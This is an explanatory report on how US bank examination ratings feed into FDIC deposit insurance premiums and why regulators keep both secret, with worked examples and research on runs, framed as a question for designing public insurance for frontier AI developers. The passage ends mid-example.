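# Confidential Bank Ratings and Public Risk Premiums: Should AI Developers Be Charged Different Rates Openly?

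## How bank examination ratings set deposit insurance premiums

Deposit insurance repays a bank's depositors if the bank fails. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, has provided it since 1934, and banks fund it through premiums, which the FDIC calls assessments. Riskier banks pay higher rates. The FDIC judges a bank's risk partly from its published accounts and partly from a grade given by government examiners, and federal rules keep both the grade and the resulting rate confidential. The designers of public insurance for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would have to decide whether to copy that secrecy or publish each developer's rate.

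### Deposits, runs and the insurance fund

FDIC insurance covers $250,000 per depositor, per bank, for each category of account ownership. A company with $2 million in a single account therefore has $250,000 insured and $1.75 million uninsured. If its bank fails, the FDIC repays the $250,000 in full. The company ordinarily has to wait for the rest, and how much it recovers depends on what the failed bank's assets sell for. Wack (2026), in *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*, described a group of community banks that plans to sell extra cover above the FDIC limit.

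Banks lend out most of their deposits or use them to buy securities, and they cannot turn a thirty-year mortgage back into cash within days without taking a loss. A run is a rush by creditors to withdraw money because each fears that the others will withdraw first. A large enough run forces the bank to sell assets at poor prices, and the losses can ruin a bank that might otherwise have survived. Fully insured depositors have little reason to join a run, but uninsured depositors have good reason to withdraw early.

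The government sometimes rescues uninsured depositors anyway, though they cannot count on it. In March 2023 it protected all depositors at two failed banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, under an exception for threats to the wider financial system. The law requires the FDIC to recover the cost of such a rescue from the industry, so it imposed a special charge on banks to recoup an estimated $16.7 billion.

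Banks pay regular premiums into the Deposit Insurance Fund, which covers the cost of repaying insured depositors and winding up failed banks. How the FDIC divides this cost among banks affects their behavior. If every bank pays the same rate, careful banks subsidize reckless ones, and a bank that takes on more risk keeps the profits while the other banks share the insurance cost. A risk-based premium, which rises with the insurer's estimate of the risk a bank poses, is meant to correct this. Setting one requires a measure of risk, and US supervisors already had examination ratings.

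### The CAMELS rating

Examiners visit a bank, read its loan files, question its managers and then grade it. The grade goes by the name CAMELS, after its six components:

- **Capital adequacy:** whether the bank has enough of its owners' money to absorb losses.
- **Asset quality:** how likely its loans and securities are to lose value.
- **Management:** how well its board and executives run the bank and control its risks.
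- **Earnings:** how much it earns, and how dependably.
- **Liquidity:** whether it can meet withdrawals and other payments when they fall due.
- **Sensitivity to market risk:** how much it would lose if interest rates or market prices moved.

Each component receives a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the bank receives a composite rating on the same scale. Under the usual reading, given by Lopez (1999) in *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions*, a 1 or 2 means few if any supervisory concerns, while a 3, 4 or 5 means moderate to extreme ones. Bankers therefore most fear a downgrade from 2 to 3. The composite is usually close to the component scores, but examiners set it by judgment rather than by averaging, and they are currently instructed to give Management "special consideration".

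The system dates from 1979 and had its last major revision in 1996. It covers more than 8,500 banks and credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

On December 4, 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which federal and state supervisors coordinate their examinations, made final a further revision of CAMELS. According to FFIEC (2026), the new version keeps the basic structure of six components and a composite rating, and concentrates the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile. The council can only recommend the new version, so each agency has to adopt it for itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had not yet done so when the council acted. Newsroom America's *OCC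 Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that the OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly and that its examiners will apply the existing ratings until it adopts a change.

In the draft it published for comment in May, the council proposed to delete the "special consideration" for Management, after an analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that Management had influenced composites more than any other component (FFIEC, 2026). Under the draft, weak risk management would generally earn a Management score of 3 or worse only if it produced "material financial risk", though unreliable reporting, a failure to safeguard assets or significant lawbreaking could also justify such a score. Examiners would no longer score a bank on its plans for replacing its managers or on how it responds to auditors' and supervisors' recommendations. Weaknesses in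 risk management that had not yet hurt the bank's finances or created material financial risk could not by themselves support a composite of 4 or 5.

Banks had lobbied for much of this. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, argues that examiners use the Management score to punish banks that disobey them, regardless of the banks' finances, and wants the component abolished or replaced with a narrower one. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, objects that the changes would lead supervisors to overlook clear signs of future trouble. Both complaints have some merit, because Management is the most subjective of the six scores and also the most likely to reveal a problem before losses occur. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, found a separate concern among banks, credit unions and supervisors that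 the draft's key phrase, "material financial risk," has no clear legal meaning.

### From one rate to nine

For almost sixty years the FDIC charged every bank the same rate, whatever its risk. Garnett, Henry and colleagues (2020) trace the change in *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*. The law that created the FDIC required the uniform rate, which began at about 8.3 basis points of deposits, or 8.3 cents per $100. Bank failures in the 1980s drained the deposit insurance fund. Congress ordered a study of risk-based premiums in 1989, the FDIC recommended them the following year, and a 1991 statute required them.

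The first system took effect in 1993. The FDIC sorted banks into three groups by capital and three by supervisory rating, which gave nine risk classes, with these rates in basis points:

| Capital group | CAMELS 1 or 2 | CAMELS 3 | CAMELS 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| Adequately capitalized | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 29 | 30 | 31 |

Some commenters asked the FDIC to rely on objective figures alone. It declined because it believed that examiners' continuing contact with a bank yields better information than the bank's financial reports do. It did not want to rely on ratings alone either, because it wanted a weak bank's premium to fall as soon as the bank raised new capital. The research Lopez surveys gives some support to using both. Ratings helped predict failures even after researchers accounted for public information, but they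 quickly became less useful. In one study of the years 1988 to 1992, a statistical model built on public data predicted failure better than ratings more than two quarters old.

The spread between the best and worst rates was only 8 basis points. Garnett and colleagues explain that the fund needed money, that most of it had to come from the top class because most banks were in it, and that the FDIC feared heavy charges would cause weak banks to fail. The FDIC therefore knew that the rates understated the differences in risk.

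Even this coarse table could reveal a bank's rating. Each row contains three different rates, so an outsider who worked out a bank's capital group from its published accounts and also learned its rate could tell which column the bank was in. The FDIC restricted disclosure of a bank's risk class from the beginning because the class depended partly on confidential evaluations.

Once the fund reached its target, the law stopped the FDIC from charging premiums to well-capitalized, highly rated banks, and for almost ten years more than 95 percent of insured institutions paid nothing. Congress lifted that restriction in 2006. The FDIC then built separate pricing methods for small and large banks. It last overhauled the large-bank method in 2011 and the small-bank method in 2016.

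### Today's formula for a small bank

The small-bank method covers banks that have less than $10 billion in assets and have been insured for at least five years, according to S&P Global's summary of the rule. The FDIC calls them established small institutions. In June 2026 it proposed raising the asset threshold to $30 billion, which its staff estimated would move 76 banks from the large category to the small one (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

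The calculation, set out in LegalFix's *Assessment pricing methods*, a copy of the regulation, starts with a weighted average of the six component scores:

average rating = 0.25 × Capital + 0.20 × Assets + 0.25 × Management + 0.10 × Earnings + 0.10 × Liquidity + 0.10 × Sensitivity

The FDIC multiplies this average, and each of seven financial ratios, by a fixed number called a pricing multiplier. It adds up the results and then adds a constant:

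rate = constant + (seven ratios × their multipliers) + 1.519 × average rating

Two of the ratios, capital to assets and pre-tax income to assets, lower the rate as they rise. The other five, which raise it, measure overdue and other nonperforming loans, real estate the bank has taken over (mostly by foreclosure), deposits that came through brokers, rapid growth, and the riskiness of the loan mix. To measure the riskiness of the loan mix, the FDIC multiplies each loan type's share of the bank's assets by the rate at which banks have written off loans of that type.

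The multipliers come from a statistical model of the probability that a bank will fail. FDIC's *Assessments* (2016) introduced the present formula and based small-bank pricing on that model. The model estimates the risk of failure over three years, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Subpart A of Part 327* (2026), and the FDIC scales its output to fit between a minimum and a maximum rate. Each full point on the average rating therefore adds 1.519 basis points to a bank's annual rate.

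The composite rating separately sets a minimum and maximum for a bank's initial base rate. FDIC (2024) lists initial base rates of 5 to 32 basis points for small banks overall. These rates have applied since January 2023, when the rule in Federal Register (2022) raised the schedules by 2 basis points. The range is 5 to 18 basis points for banks with a composite of 1 or 2, 8 to 32 for those with a 3, and 18 to 32 for those with a 4 or 5. Banks with certain kinds of long-term unsecured debt then get a discount.

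The June 2026 proposal would cut rates on the small-bank schedules by 2 basis points. According to the Kansas City Fed, this would lower the overall range to 3 to 30 basis points. Because the cut would be uniform, the gaps in rates between well-rated and badly rated banks would not change.

The FDIC uses a more elaborate scorecard for large banks. The average CAMELS rating makes up 30 percent of a "performance score", and measures of how well the bank would withstand stress make up the rest. The FDIC then adjusts this score for how costly the bank's failure would be. It can also move the total, which runs from 30 to 90, by up to 15 points if it thinks the scorecard leaves something out.

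### What a downgrade costs

An established small bank with an assessment base of $1 billion pays $100,000 a year for each basis point of its rate. The assessment base, roughly the bank's total assets minus its tangible equity, is the amount to which the FDIC applies the rate. Suppose an examination moves all six of the bank's component ratings, and its composite rating, from 2 to 3, while its financial ratios don't change.

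The average rating rises from 2.0 to 3.0, so the formula adds 1 × 1.519 basis points. That comes to $151,900 a year, or just under $38,000 a quarter. But this is the right answer only if the bank sits between its floor and its ceiling both before and after. If its accounts are so strong that the formula gives less than 5 basis points, the bank has been paying the floor, and the downgrade raises the floor to 8. Here are the two cases side by side, with starting rates chosen for illustration:

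| | Bank between the limits | Bank on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Formula result, all components at 2 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Rate charged | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Formula result, all components at 3 | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| Rate charged | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Increase in basis points | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Increase in dollars a year | $151,900 | $300,000 |

The bank with the stronger accounts has the larger premium increase. Most of that increase comes from the change in its composite rating, and its component scores have little effect.

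A downgrade in Management alone, from 2 to 3, would raise the average by 0.25 and cost the first bank about $38,000 a year. The council's December revision could also affect premiums through this rating. It leaves the FDIC's weights unchanged, so Management still counts for a quarter of the average, but if examiners give fewer 3s for Management, the affected banks will pay less.

None of these sums is large for a bank of this size. The rate is more interesting for what an outsider could learn from it. The seven ratios come from banks' public quarterly reports, so anyone who knew the first bank's new rate could calculate its average component rating. If the constant and the seven ratio terms add up to 6.96 basis points, subtracting them from the rate of 11.52 leaves 4.56, and dividing that by 1.519 gives an average rating of 3.0. The smallest possible change in a single score, one point on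 a component with a 10 percent weight, moves the rate by about 0.15 basis points, which is enough to show in a rate quoted to two decimal places.

The floors and ceilings make this calculation less precise, because a bank paying exactly the minimum could have any formula result below it. But these limits also help identify the composite rating. Before discounts, a rate under 8 basis points means a composite of 1 or 2 (except for the rare established bank that has no composite yet), and a rate above 18 means a 3 or worse. The FDIC takes the ratios from the report for the end of each quarter, but it applies a new rating from the day the rating changes, splitting the quarter if necessary. A mid-quarter change in a small bank's rate would therefore reveal that examiners had changed its rating.

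No one can tell from the rate which component ratings changed. Six 3s average 3.0, and so do a 2 for Capital, a 4 for Management and 3s for everything else. Still, publishing a small bank's premium would come close to publishing its rating. Large banks' ratings are harder to work out from their premiums, because the large-bank scorecard allows for the FDIC's discretion and uses some figures that banks do not publish.

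A bank that objects to its premium can ask the FDIC within 90 days to review its risk assignment, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) it cannot use that procedure to dispute the underlying CAMELS rating. It must dispute the rating with the supervisor that issued it.

### Other consequences of a downgrade

For most banks, the premium is a minor consequence of a bad rating. The Bank Policy Institute complains that CAMELS began as an internal tool for supervisors and now carries binding legal and financial consequences, including bans on mergers and acquisitions. A composite of 3 or worse generally disqualifies a bank from faster approval of mergers and new branches. Some banks belong to financial holding companies, which are groups permitted to engage in businesses such as insurance and securities underwriting. An unsatisfactory composite or Management score at one of these banks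 can stop the whole group from entering new lines of business, or buying companies in them, until the bank recovers.

A poor rating also brings examiners back sooner. Small banks in good condition can go 18 months between full examinations instead of 12. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) announced a rule in September that makes more banks eligible by size, but a bank also needs a composite rating of 1 or 2 to qualify. A poor rating can lead to formal enforcement action, and it affects the terms on which the bank can borrow from the Federal Reserve.

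## What is kept secret, and by which rules

Anyone can look up a US bank's accounts and the formula the FDIC uses to set its premium. But a bank breaks federal rules if it publishes its examination rating or its premium without permission, even if they are favorable.

Confidential supervisory information is the legal term for examination reports, ratings and related records that by law belong to the supervisor and that the bank may not disclose without permission. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter *Monthly Deposits* (2026), the OCC proposes that the term cover supervision and enforcement records, examination reports, letters between supervisor and bank, investigation files, internal memos and testimony about supervision.

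The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a draft rewrite of the agency's confidentiality rules, proposes an even broader definition. It would protect any FDIC record that the agency may withhold from the public, plus any information "derived from or related to" such a record, so a bank could not avoid the rule by paraphrasing its examination report. The definition excludes documents that a bank prepares for its own business and keeps in its own files. A bank may therefore tell investors that its property loans are going bad, but not that examiners criticized those loans.

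### Who may see what

| Information | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| CAMELS rating | Supervisors; the bank's directors, officers and employees; others mostly with the supervisor's permission |
| Premium rate | The FDIC and the bank; others only within the limits described below |
| Premium formula | Anyone, because the FDIC publishes it as a regulation |
| Quarterly accounts | Anyone |

What supervisors keep secret has changed over time. Margaret Tahyar, a lawyer at Davis Polk & Wardwell, describes some of the changes in *Are Banking Regulators Special?* (2018). The FDIC did not open banks' quarterly accounts to the public until 1972, and even then people had to request them and pay for the search. At first, supervisors did not show the ratings even to a bank's own managers. Since 1990 they have published one kind of grade, for how well a bank meets its obligations under the Community Reinvestment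 Act, a law about serving local communities.

The law requires supervisors to publish final enforcement orders, so outsiders can learn that a bank is in serious trouble without seeing its rating.

### How the law keeps a rating secret

A reporter who wants to know a particular bank's rating could ask the FDIC under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The FDIC would refuse, because one exemption covers material "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" that bank supervisors prepare or use. According to Tahyar, the banking regulators wrote the exemption's wording themselves and have used it to keep much more than examination reports secret.

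The exemption allows an agency to withhold a record, but it doesn't stop other people who have the record from sharing it. The reporter could ask the examiner who wrote the report, but a federal criminal statute prohibits examiners from disclosing examination results.

The bank also knows its rating. The agencies try to keep the bank from disclosing it by claiming ownership of the examination report, including any copy in the bank's files. In the FDIC's draft, confidential information held by anyone "remains the property of the FDIC". On this theory, a banker who hands over the report is giving away government property. The FDIC's *Non-Public Supervisory Information* (2005), a letter to banks, warned that people who disclose such information without permission may face criminal penalties under 18 U.S.C. § 641, a general statute on the theft and misuse of federal property.

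The remaining item is the premium, which someone can often use to calculate a small bank's average rating, as the worked example showed. Two paragraphs of the FDIC's premium regulation, 12 CFR 327.4 (reproduced in LegalFix's *Assessment rates*), deal with this. With each quarterly invoice, the FDIC sends the bank its risk classification, which the regulation calls an "assessment risk assignment."

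- **Paragraph (d)** applies the confidentiality rules to the part of the assignment that reflects "any supervisory evaluation or confidential information".
- **Paragraph (e)** forbids a bank to state its assignment in an advertisement "or in any other public place or manner", unless the FDIC permits it or the law requires it.

Paragraph (d) protects only part of the assignment but applies to both private conversations and public statements, while paragraph (e) restricts only public statements but covers the whole assignment. A bank might argue that it can privately share the part of its premium that comes from its published accounts, but this would be of little use to anyone because outsiders can already calculate that part.

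The agencies leave themselves more freedom than they give banks. The FDIC's draft would let its chairperson disclose any confidential information for "good cause", a test that includes whether disclosure would threaten financial stability. Tahyar reports that New York's financial regulator used a similar power to publish its ratings of the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ. During the financial crisis, a member of Congress posted a confidential examination report on Wachovia, a large bank, on a public website without permission, and someone later leaked Wells Fargo's CAMELS ratings. Even after a leak, the bank must keep the information confidential, so it may be unable to correct a misleading account of its own examination.

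### How strong is the legal basis?

Tahyar argues that the legal basis for this secrecy is weaker than most bankers assume. One statute restricts what examiners may disclose, and another lets the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, publish the examination of a national bank that has not responded to it satisfactorily. She finds no federal statute that expressly prohibits anyone else from disclosing a rating. Banks are bound instead by the agencies' claim to own the information, which the agencies made by regulation in the late 1960s, after the Freedom of Information Act introduced its exemption. The regulation relies on a general law about government property, which she suspects regulators used because they had nothing more specific.

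Tahyar's firm advises banks, and her article argues for less secrecy, but the regulators' own documents fit her account. The only criminal statute the FDIC cited in its 2005 letter is the one on government property. In a proposal published in August, OCC (2026) writes that its current rules suggest unauthorized disclosure may be a crime. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) reports that the OCC would delete the references to criminal prosecution and that the FDIC would not. The statute itself would remain in force.

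Tahyar's objection has less force against the ban on publishing premiums. The FDIC issued its premium regulation under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, so paragraph (e) does not depend on the ownership claim. A bank could still argue that the Act doesn't authorize a ban on truthful statements, but that would be a different argument from hers.

Few banks are likely to test either point in court, because the agency they sued would be grading them again within 18 months. Tahyar similarly observes that banks rarely appeal their ratings, partly because they fear that examiners will remember the appeal. A legislature that set up public insurance for AI developers could avoid the dispute by stating in the statute who may publish a premium.

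### Why a good rating may not be advertised

Tahyar asks why banks should not have the option of publishing their ratings. The usual reasons for secrecy are that a bad rating might start a run and that publicity might make banks and examiners less frank. Neither seems a strong reason to stop a bank from announcing that it has a 1, the best rating. Yet the FDIC forbids banks to advertise even the lowest premium, and does not explain why in its regulation.

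The best justification for keeping ratings secret is that voluntary disclosure by strong banks would expose the weak ones, a process economists call unraveling. For example, suppose four banks each have $100 million of uninsured deposits, and the depositors' expected annual losses are 8 basis points at Bank A, 12 at Bank B, 20 at Bank C and 40 at Bank D. Depositors know these four figures but not which bank has which. They demand extra interest equal to the loss they expect, and an official rating would reveal a bank's true figure.

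If no bank discloses its rating, depositors treat all four alike and demand the average, (8 + 12 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 20 basis points. Bank A is overpaying by 12 basis points, so it publishes its rating. Depositors now know that the safest bank isn't among the other three, so they raise the rate for those three to (12 + 20 + 40) / 3 = 24 basis points. The table shows what happens next.

| Extra interest, in basis points | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C | Bank D |
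|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bank discloses | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A discloses | 8 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| A and B disclose | 8 | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| A, B and C disclose | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 |

Bank C had no reason to disclose its rating at the start, because the average rate matched its own risk. It publishes the rating only because depositors have come to see silence as a sign of greater risk. Bank D never publishes anything, but depositors work out its condition anyway. The extra interest Bank D pays doubles from $200,000 to $400,000 a year, although nothing about the bank has changed.

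The four banks together pay $800,000 both before and after disclosure. In this example, disclosure only shifts the cost from the safer banks to the riskier ones, as a risk-based premium is also meant to do. The example leaves out the risk that Bank D's depositors might withdraw their money instead of asking for more interest, and the case for preventing disclosure depends on that risk.

The example also shows why a narrower ban would fail. If the FDIC banned the publication only of ratings of 3 or worse, banks rated 1 or 2 could publish theirs, and depositors would infer that the rest had worse ratings. Letting banks advertise their premiums would have the same effect, because a low enough rate reveals a composite rating of 1 or 2. To conceal which banks are weak, the FDIC therefore has to stop strong banks from disclosing their ratings and premiums too. As a result, a sound bank cannot use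 its rating to rebut a false rumor.

Real disclosure might stop partway. The argument assumes that depositors notice which banks are silent and that disclosure has no drawbacks for a bank. But a bank that advertises a 1 this year would have to explain its silence if it stopped next year, which could discourage it from disclosing at all. If disclosure cost each bank the equivalent of 11 basis points, Banks A and B would still publish, since each would save 12. Bank C would save only 10 and would stay silent, and depositors could not tell it from Bank D. Depositors can also judge banks by their public accounts, so they would read less into silence. Since the ban covers every bank, there is little direct evidence of how far unraveling of CAMELS ratings would go. Even so, Tahyar's option could easily become an obligation in practice.

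### The 2005 warning about insurers

Unraveling can also happen in private, without advertisements, when someone with bargaining power asks every bank for its rating. By 2005, some insurers were asking banks for their CAMELS ratings before agreeing to provide directors' and officers' liability insurance, which covers a company's leaders when someone sues them over how they ran it.

When insurers asked banks for their ratings, a bank with a 1 would have been glad to answer, so an insurer might have assumed the worst about a bank that refused. In February 2005 the FDIC, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of Thrift Supervision, which then supervised savings institutions, issued a joint advisory. According to the FDIC's letter summarizing it, the law prohibits banks from giving ratings to insurers and other unrelated parties without the regulator's permission, except in very limited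 circumstances. The agencies also asked the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state insurance regulators, to help stop the requests.

As a result, a public insurer sets its prices partly by a rating that private insurers of the same bank may not see, so the private insurers have to rely on public accounts and their own questions. If private companies insured AI developers against ordinary losses and a public insurer covered extreme ones, the public insurer would likewise have to decide whether to share its risk assessments with the private companies, separately from whether to publish them.

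### The FDIC's 2026 proposal

The FDIC had not significantly revised its disclosure rules for about 30 years when it published its proposal on June 30, 2026. Under the existing rules, a bank needs the FDIC's approval for almost any disclosure outside its own staff, even to its auditor. The main exception lets a bank share certain examination materials with its parent company. The OCC and the Federal Reserve already let banks share their material with lawyers and auditors without asking for approval.

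The FDIC would drop the approval requirement where a bank has a business reason to share information with any of the following:

- companies in the same corporate group
- outside lawyers, accountants and auditors
- a shareholder with more than half of the voting stock
- certain service providers, including financial technology companies
- a person to whom the bank has offered a senior executive job
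- another insured bank with which it is considering a merger, up to three such banks in five years unless they have signed a merger agreement

Recipients outside the corporate group would have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement would limit how they may use the information, forbid them from passing it on, and allow the FDIC to sue if they broke it. The FDIC does not name insurers or small shareholders among the permitted recipients, so insurers that want ratings for underwriting would still need its permission.

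The practical effect would be small. The FDIC received about 2,900 requests to disclose confidential information over ten years and estimates that its proposal would have made 655 of them unnecessary. It puts the direct savings for the whole industry at about $20,000 a year, though banks would also avoid a wait that can average up to two weeks. The new permission would cover only the FDIC's own information, so if the OCC had rated a bank, the OCC's rules would still apply to that rating.

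The proposal would generally let a bank disclose confidential information once it is 25 years old, so a rating from 2001 could become public in 2026. The FDIC thinks the need for secrecy fades with time and that old records may be useful to researchers. It also asked for comments on letting law firms or trade associations combine confidential information from many banks, and on how to stop readers from identifying individual banks in the results.

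The proposal would change almost nothing for premiums. It would update two cross-references in paragraph (d) of the premium regulation to point to the new definition and restrictions, and it would leave the advertising ban in paragraph (e) unchanged. When Morrison Foerster described the FDIC and OCC proposals in September, neither was final, and the agencies were accepting comments until October 5. The FDIC does not appear to have issued a final rule since then.

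### International and Canadian rules

Secrecy about premiums is also an international norm, though the wording has recently become less strict. The International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI) publishes a standard that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use to assess national schemes. Its 2014 version required that the ratings and rankings of individual banks under a risk-based premium system "are kept confidential". The current version, IADI (2025), approved that September, makes them "subject to appropriate confidentiality restrictions".

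The old wording ruled out publishing a bank's rating. Under the new wording, a deposit insurer could perhaps publish some of this information and defend its remaining restrictions as appropriate. The change may only be a drafting preference, and IADI does not recommend publication. Both versions require the insurer to make how it calculates premiums transparent to member banks, so IADI distinguishes between method and result much as the FDIC does.

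The standard also calls for leaving a large share of deposits, by value, "exposed to market discipline", meaning that large depositors should have reason to watch their banks and avoid risky ones. The insurer's own rating would help them do so, but under the standard the insurer should restrict access to it.

Canada has stricter and more explicit rules than the United States. Its public deposit insurer publishes its premium formula in a by-law that took effect in April 2026 (Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation, 2025). A bank can earn up to 100 points: 60 for financial measures such as capital and liquidity, 25 for its examiner's rating, and 15 for meeting the insurer's data and planning requirements without showing weaknesses that call for closer monitoring. The total places the bank in one of five categories, and banks in each category pay a fixed percentage of the maximum rate.

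| Category | Total score | Share of the maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 or more | 22.5% |
| 2 | 80 to under 90 | 27% |
| 3 | 65 to under 80 | 40.5% |
| 4 | 50 to under 65 | 72.9% |
| 5 | Under 50 | 100% |

The worst banks therefore pay more than four times the rate of the best. The insurer tells each bank its category twice a year.

A separate by-law, Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation (1993), forbids a bank to disclose, "directly or indirectly", its category, premium rate, total score or score on any individual factor. The ban also covers the examiner's rating, the stage of official intervention if the bank is in difficulty, and certain other information that could be used to work out the scores for the non-financial factors. A bank may share this information with its affiliates, directors, employees, auditors and lawyers if it ensures that the information stays confidential. The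 ban has covered the category, rate and score since at least January 2002, when they appeared in an amendment, Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation (2002).

Canadian regulators have thus explicitly protected the premium, whereas the FDIC's paragraph (d) protects only the part of a premium that reflects supervisory judgment. Unusually, the Canadian by-law does not stop a bank from revealing its rating if an examiner gave it the rating directly and did not prohibit disclosure. This exception does not cover the premium category.

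A leaked Canadian category would reveal less than a leaked American rate. For example, a Canadian bank with 55 points for its financial measures and the full 15 for planning and monitoring has 70 before the examiner's rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 8. A rating of 1, 2 or 3 would add 25, 22 or 20 points and put the bank in category 1. A 4 or 5 would put it in category 2, and anything worse in category 3. Even an outsider who knew both the category and the other 70 points could only narrow the rating to two or three possibilities.

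## Would a published bad rating start a run?

Regulators' main reason for hiding ratings is that a bad one might cause a run. Mathewson (1986), in *From Confidential Supervision to Market Discipline*, quotes a Treasury official's sworn statement, cited by a federal appeals court in 1955, that the public would misunderstand examination reports because it could not tell important criticisms from trivial ones. Mathewson also describes a run that a reputable New York bank survived in the early 1900s. It was set off by a newspaper's false report that an employee had fled with a large sum and that accountants were working at night to find out how much. The employee was on sick leave, and the "accountants" were workmen repairing the fixtures.

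If a false rumor can do that, a true and official grade might do worse. But for publication to ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived, four things have to be true:

1. The rating gives creditors information they do not already have.
2. Enough of them can withdraw quickly.
3. Their withdrawals destroy value that the bank would have kept if they had waited.
4. Nothing else, such as deposit insurance or emergency lending, stops the run.

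### What a rating adds to public information

Outsiders can already roughly guess a bank's rating. Gaul, Jones and Uysal (2019), in *Forecasting High-Risk Composite CAMELS Ratings*, tested several statistical models on ratings from 1984 to 2015 and found the standard one adequate for predicting which banks would get a 3, 4 or 5. Private firms sell imitations of the ratings. Bert Ely, a banking consultant, told American Banker, in *Bank Exam Ratings May Not Be as Secret as You Think*, that an outsider can probably get within one notch of the actual rating. An error of one notch can matter a good deal, though, if it confuses a 2 with a 3.

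The FDIC reveals more about the largest banks. Every quarter it publishes the combined assets of all banks rated 4 or 5, without naming them. Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public* points out that when this total was $49 billion, each of the ten largest banks had more than $300 billion in assets. If one of them had joined the list, the total would have jumped and anyone could have worked out which bank it was.

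Whether a published bad rating would start a run depends on the part of the rating that outsiders cannot guess. To isolate that part, DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998), in *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, used banks' published accounts to predict 3,992 ratings of 1,079 national banks from 1986 to 1995. The most likely rating under their model matched the real one 79 percent of the time. They treated the gap between the expected and actual ratings as the examiners' private information. If the expected rating was 2.2 and the examiners gave a 3, for example, their private information was bad news equal to 0.8 of a grade.

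They then compared this measure with the price of subordinated debt at 61 parent companies. Holders of subordinated debt get paid only after depositors and other creditors, so they have good reason to worry about failure and demand extra interest when they do. A typical increase in examiners' bad news (one standard deviation, or about a quarter of a grade) was associated with a rise in this extra interest of about 28 basis points, or 13 percent of the average. The same imprecise estimate implies that a full grade of bad news would add about 107 basis points.

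Bad news from examinations up to four months old also predicted further increases over the next nine months, so investors were still learning what the examiners had already found. Good news had no predictive power, probably because managers had already announced it.

This is decent evidence that bad ratings contain news, but it doesn't show that the news would cause a run, because holders of subordinated debt cannot withdraw their money on demand. They can only sell the bonds to someone else at a lower price. A bad rating may also reassure investors somewhat, because it means supervisors are likely to step in. The journal version, *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (DeYoung et al., 2001), concludes that investors do price in the likely regulatory response, although the 1998 version found almost no sign of this.

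Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000), in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, found that supervisors were generally worse than stock or bond market indicators at predicting how large bank holding companies would perform, except when they had recently inspected the company. An earlier version of the paper covered 184 companies from 1989 to 1992. According to DeYoung and colleagues, it found that past supervisory ratings explained only 4.1 percent of the variation in bond ratings that the bond ratings' own history left unexplained. For stock returns and other shareholder measures, the figure was only 1.6 percent.

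Ratings also go stale. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, ranked 9,880 banks by the ratings they held at the end of 1987, and again by a model built on seven ratios from public accounts. In the two years from April 1988, 244 of the banks failed. The table shows the share of these failures that each method had placed in its worst tenth.

| Age of the ratings included | Ratings | Public-data model |
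|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter only | 89% | 87% |
| Latest two quarters | 88% | 87% |
| Latest three quarters | 78% | 85% |
| Latest four quarters | 73% | 86% |
| All ages | 74% | 88% |
| Older than four quarters only | 59% | 95% |

Fresh ratings did about as well as the model, and old ones did far worse. The comparison is a little unfair to examiners, because their visits force banks to admit losses, which makes the public accounts more accurate. An old rating can also be useful alongside newer data. Hirtle and Lopez (1999) found that the private information from an examination still helped explain a bank's current rating 6 to 12 quarters later.

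Small, healthy banks can be examined every 18 months, and on that schedule a rating is more than six months old two-thirds of the time. Bad ratings tend to be fresher because examiners return sooner to weak banks, and fresh bad ratings are the kind that worry regulators. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) finds that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. Some of that accuracy comes from their power to close banks rather than from foresight. Jerome Fons, then an executive at a rating firm, told American Banker that supervisors are highly likely to close a bank they have rated 5, so the rating matters whether or not it is the best forecast. An outside model therefore can't fully replace a forecast by the people who decide whether to close the bank.

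### Who can leave, and what it costs the bank

The danger comes from uninsured depositors and from other lenders who renew their loans every few days or weeks. William Ogden, whom the government installed as chairman of Continental Illinois after a run on that bank in 1984, told Time, in *Banking Takes a Beating*, that in a modern run a bank finds it harder and harder to borrow large sums in the money markets, rather than facing lines at the teller windows. *Bank Financial Restatements and Market Discipline* (2018) reports that depositors withdrew money after banks corrected misreported financial statements, and that the outflow was larger among the uninsured.

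The withdrawals could ruin a sound bank if it loses too much by selling assets in a hurry. Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans, and owes its depositors $90 million, which leaves the owners a stake of $10 million. If it has to sell loans quickly, it gets 85 cents on the dollar.

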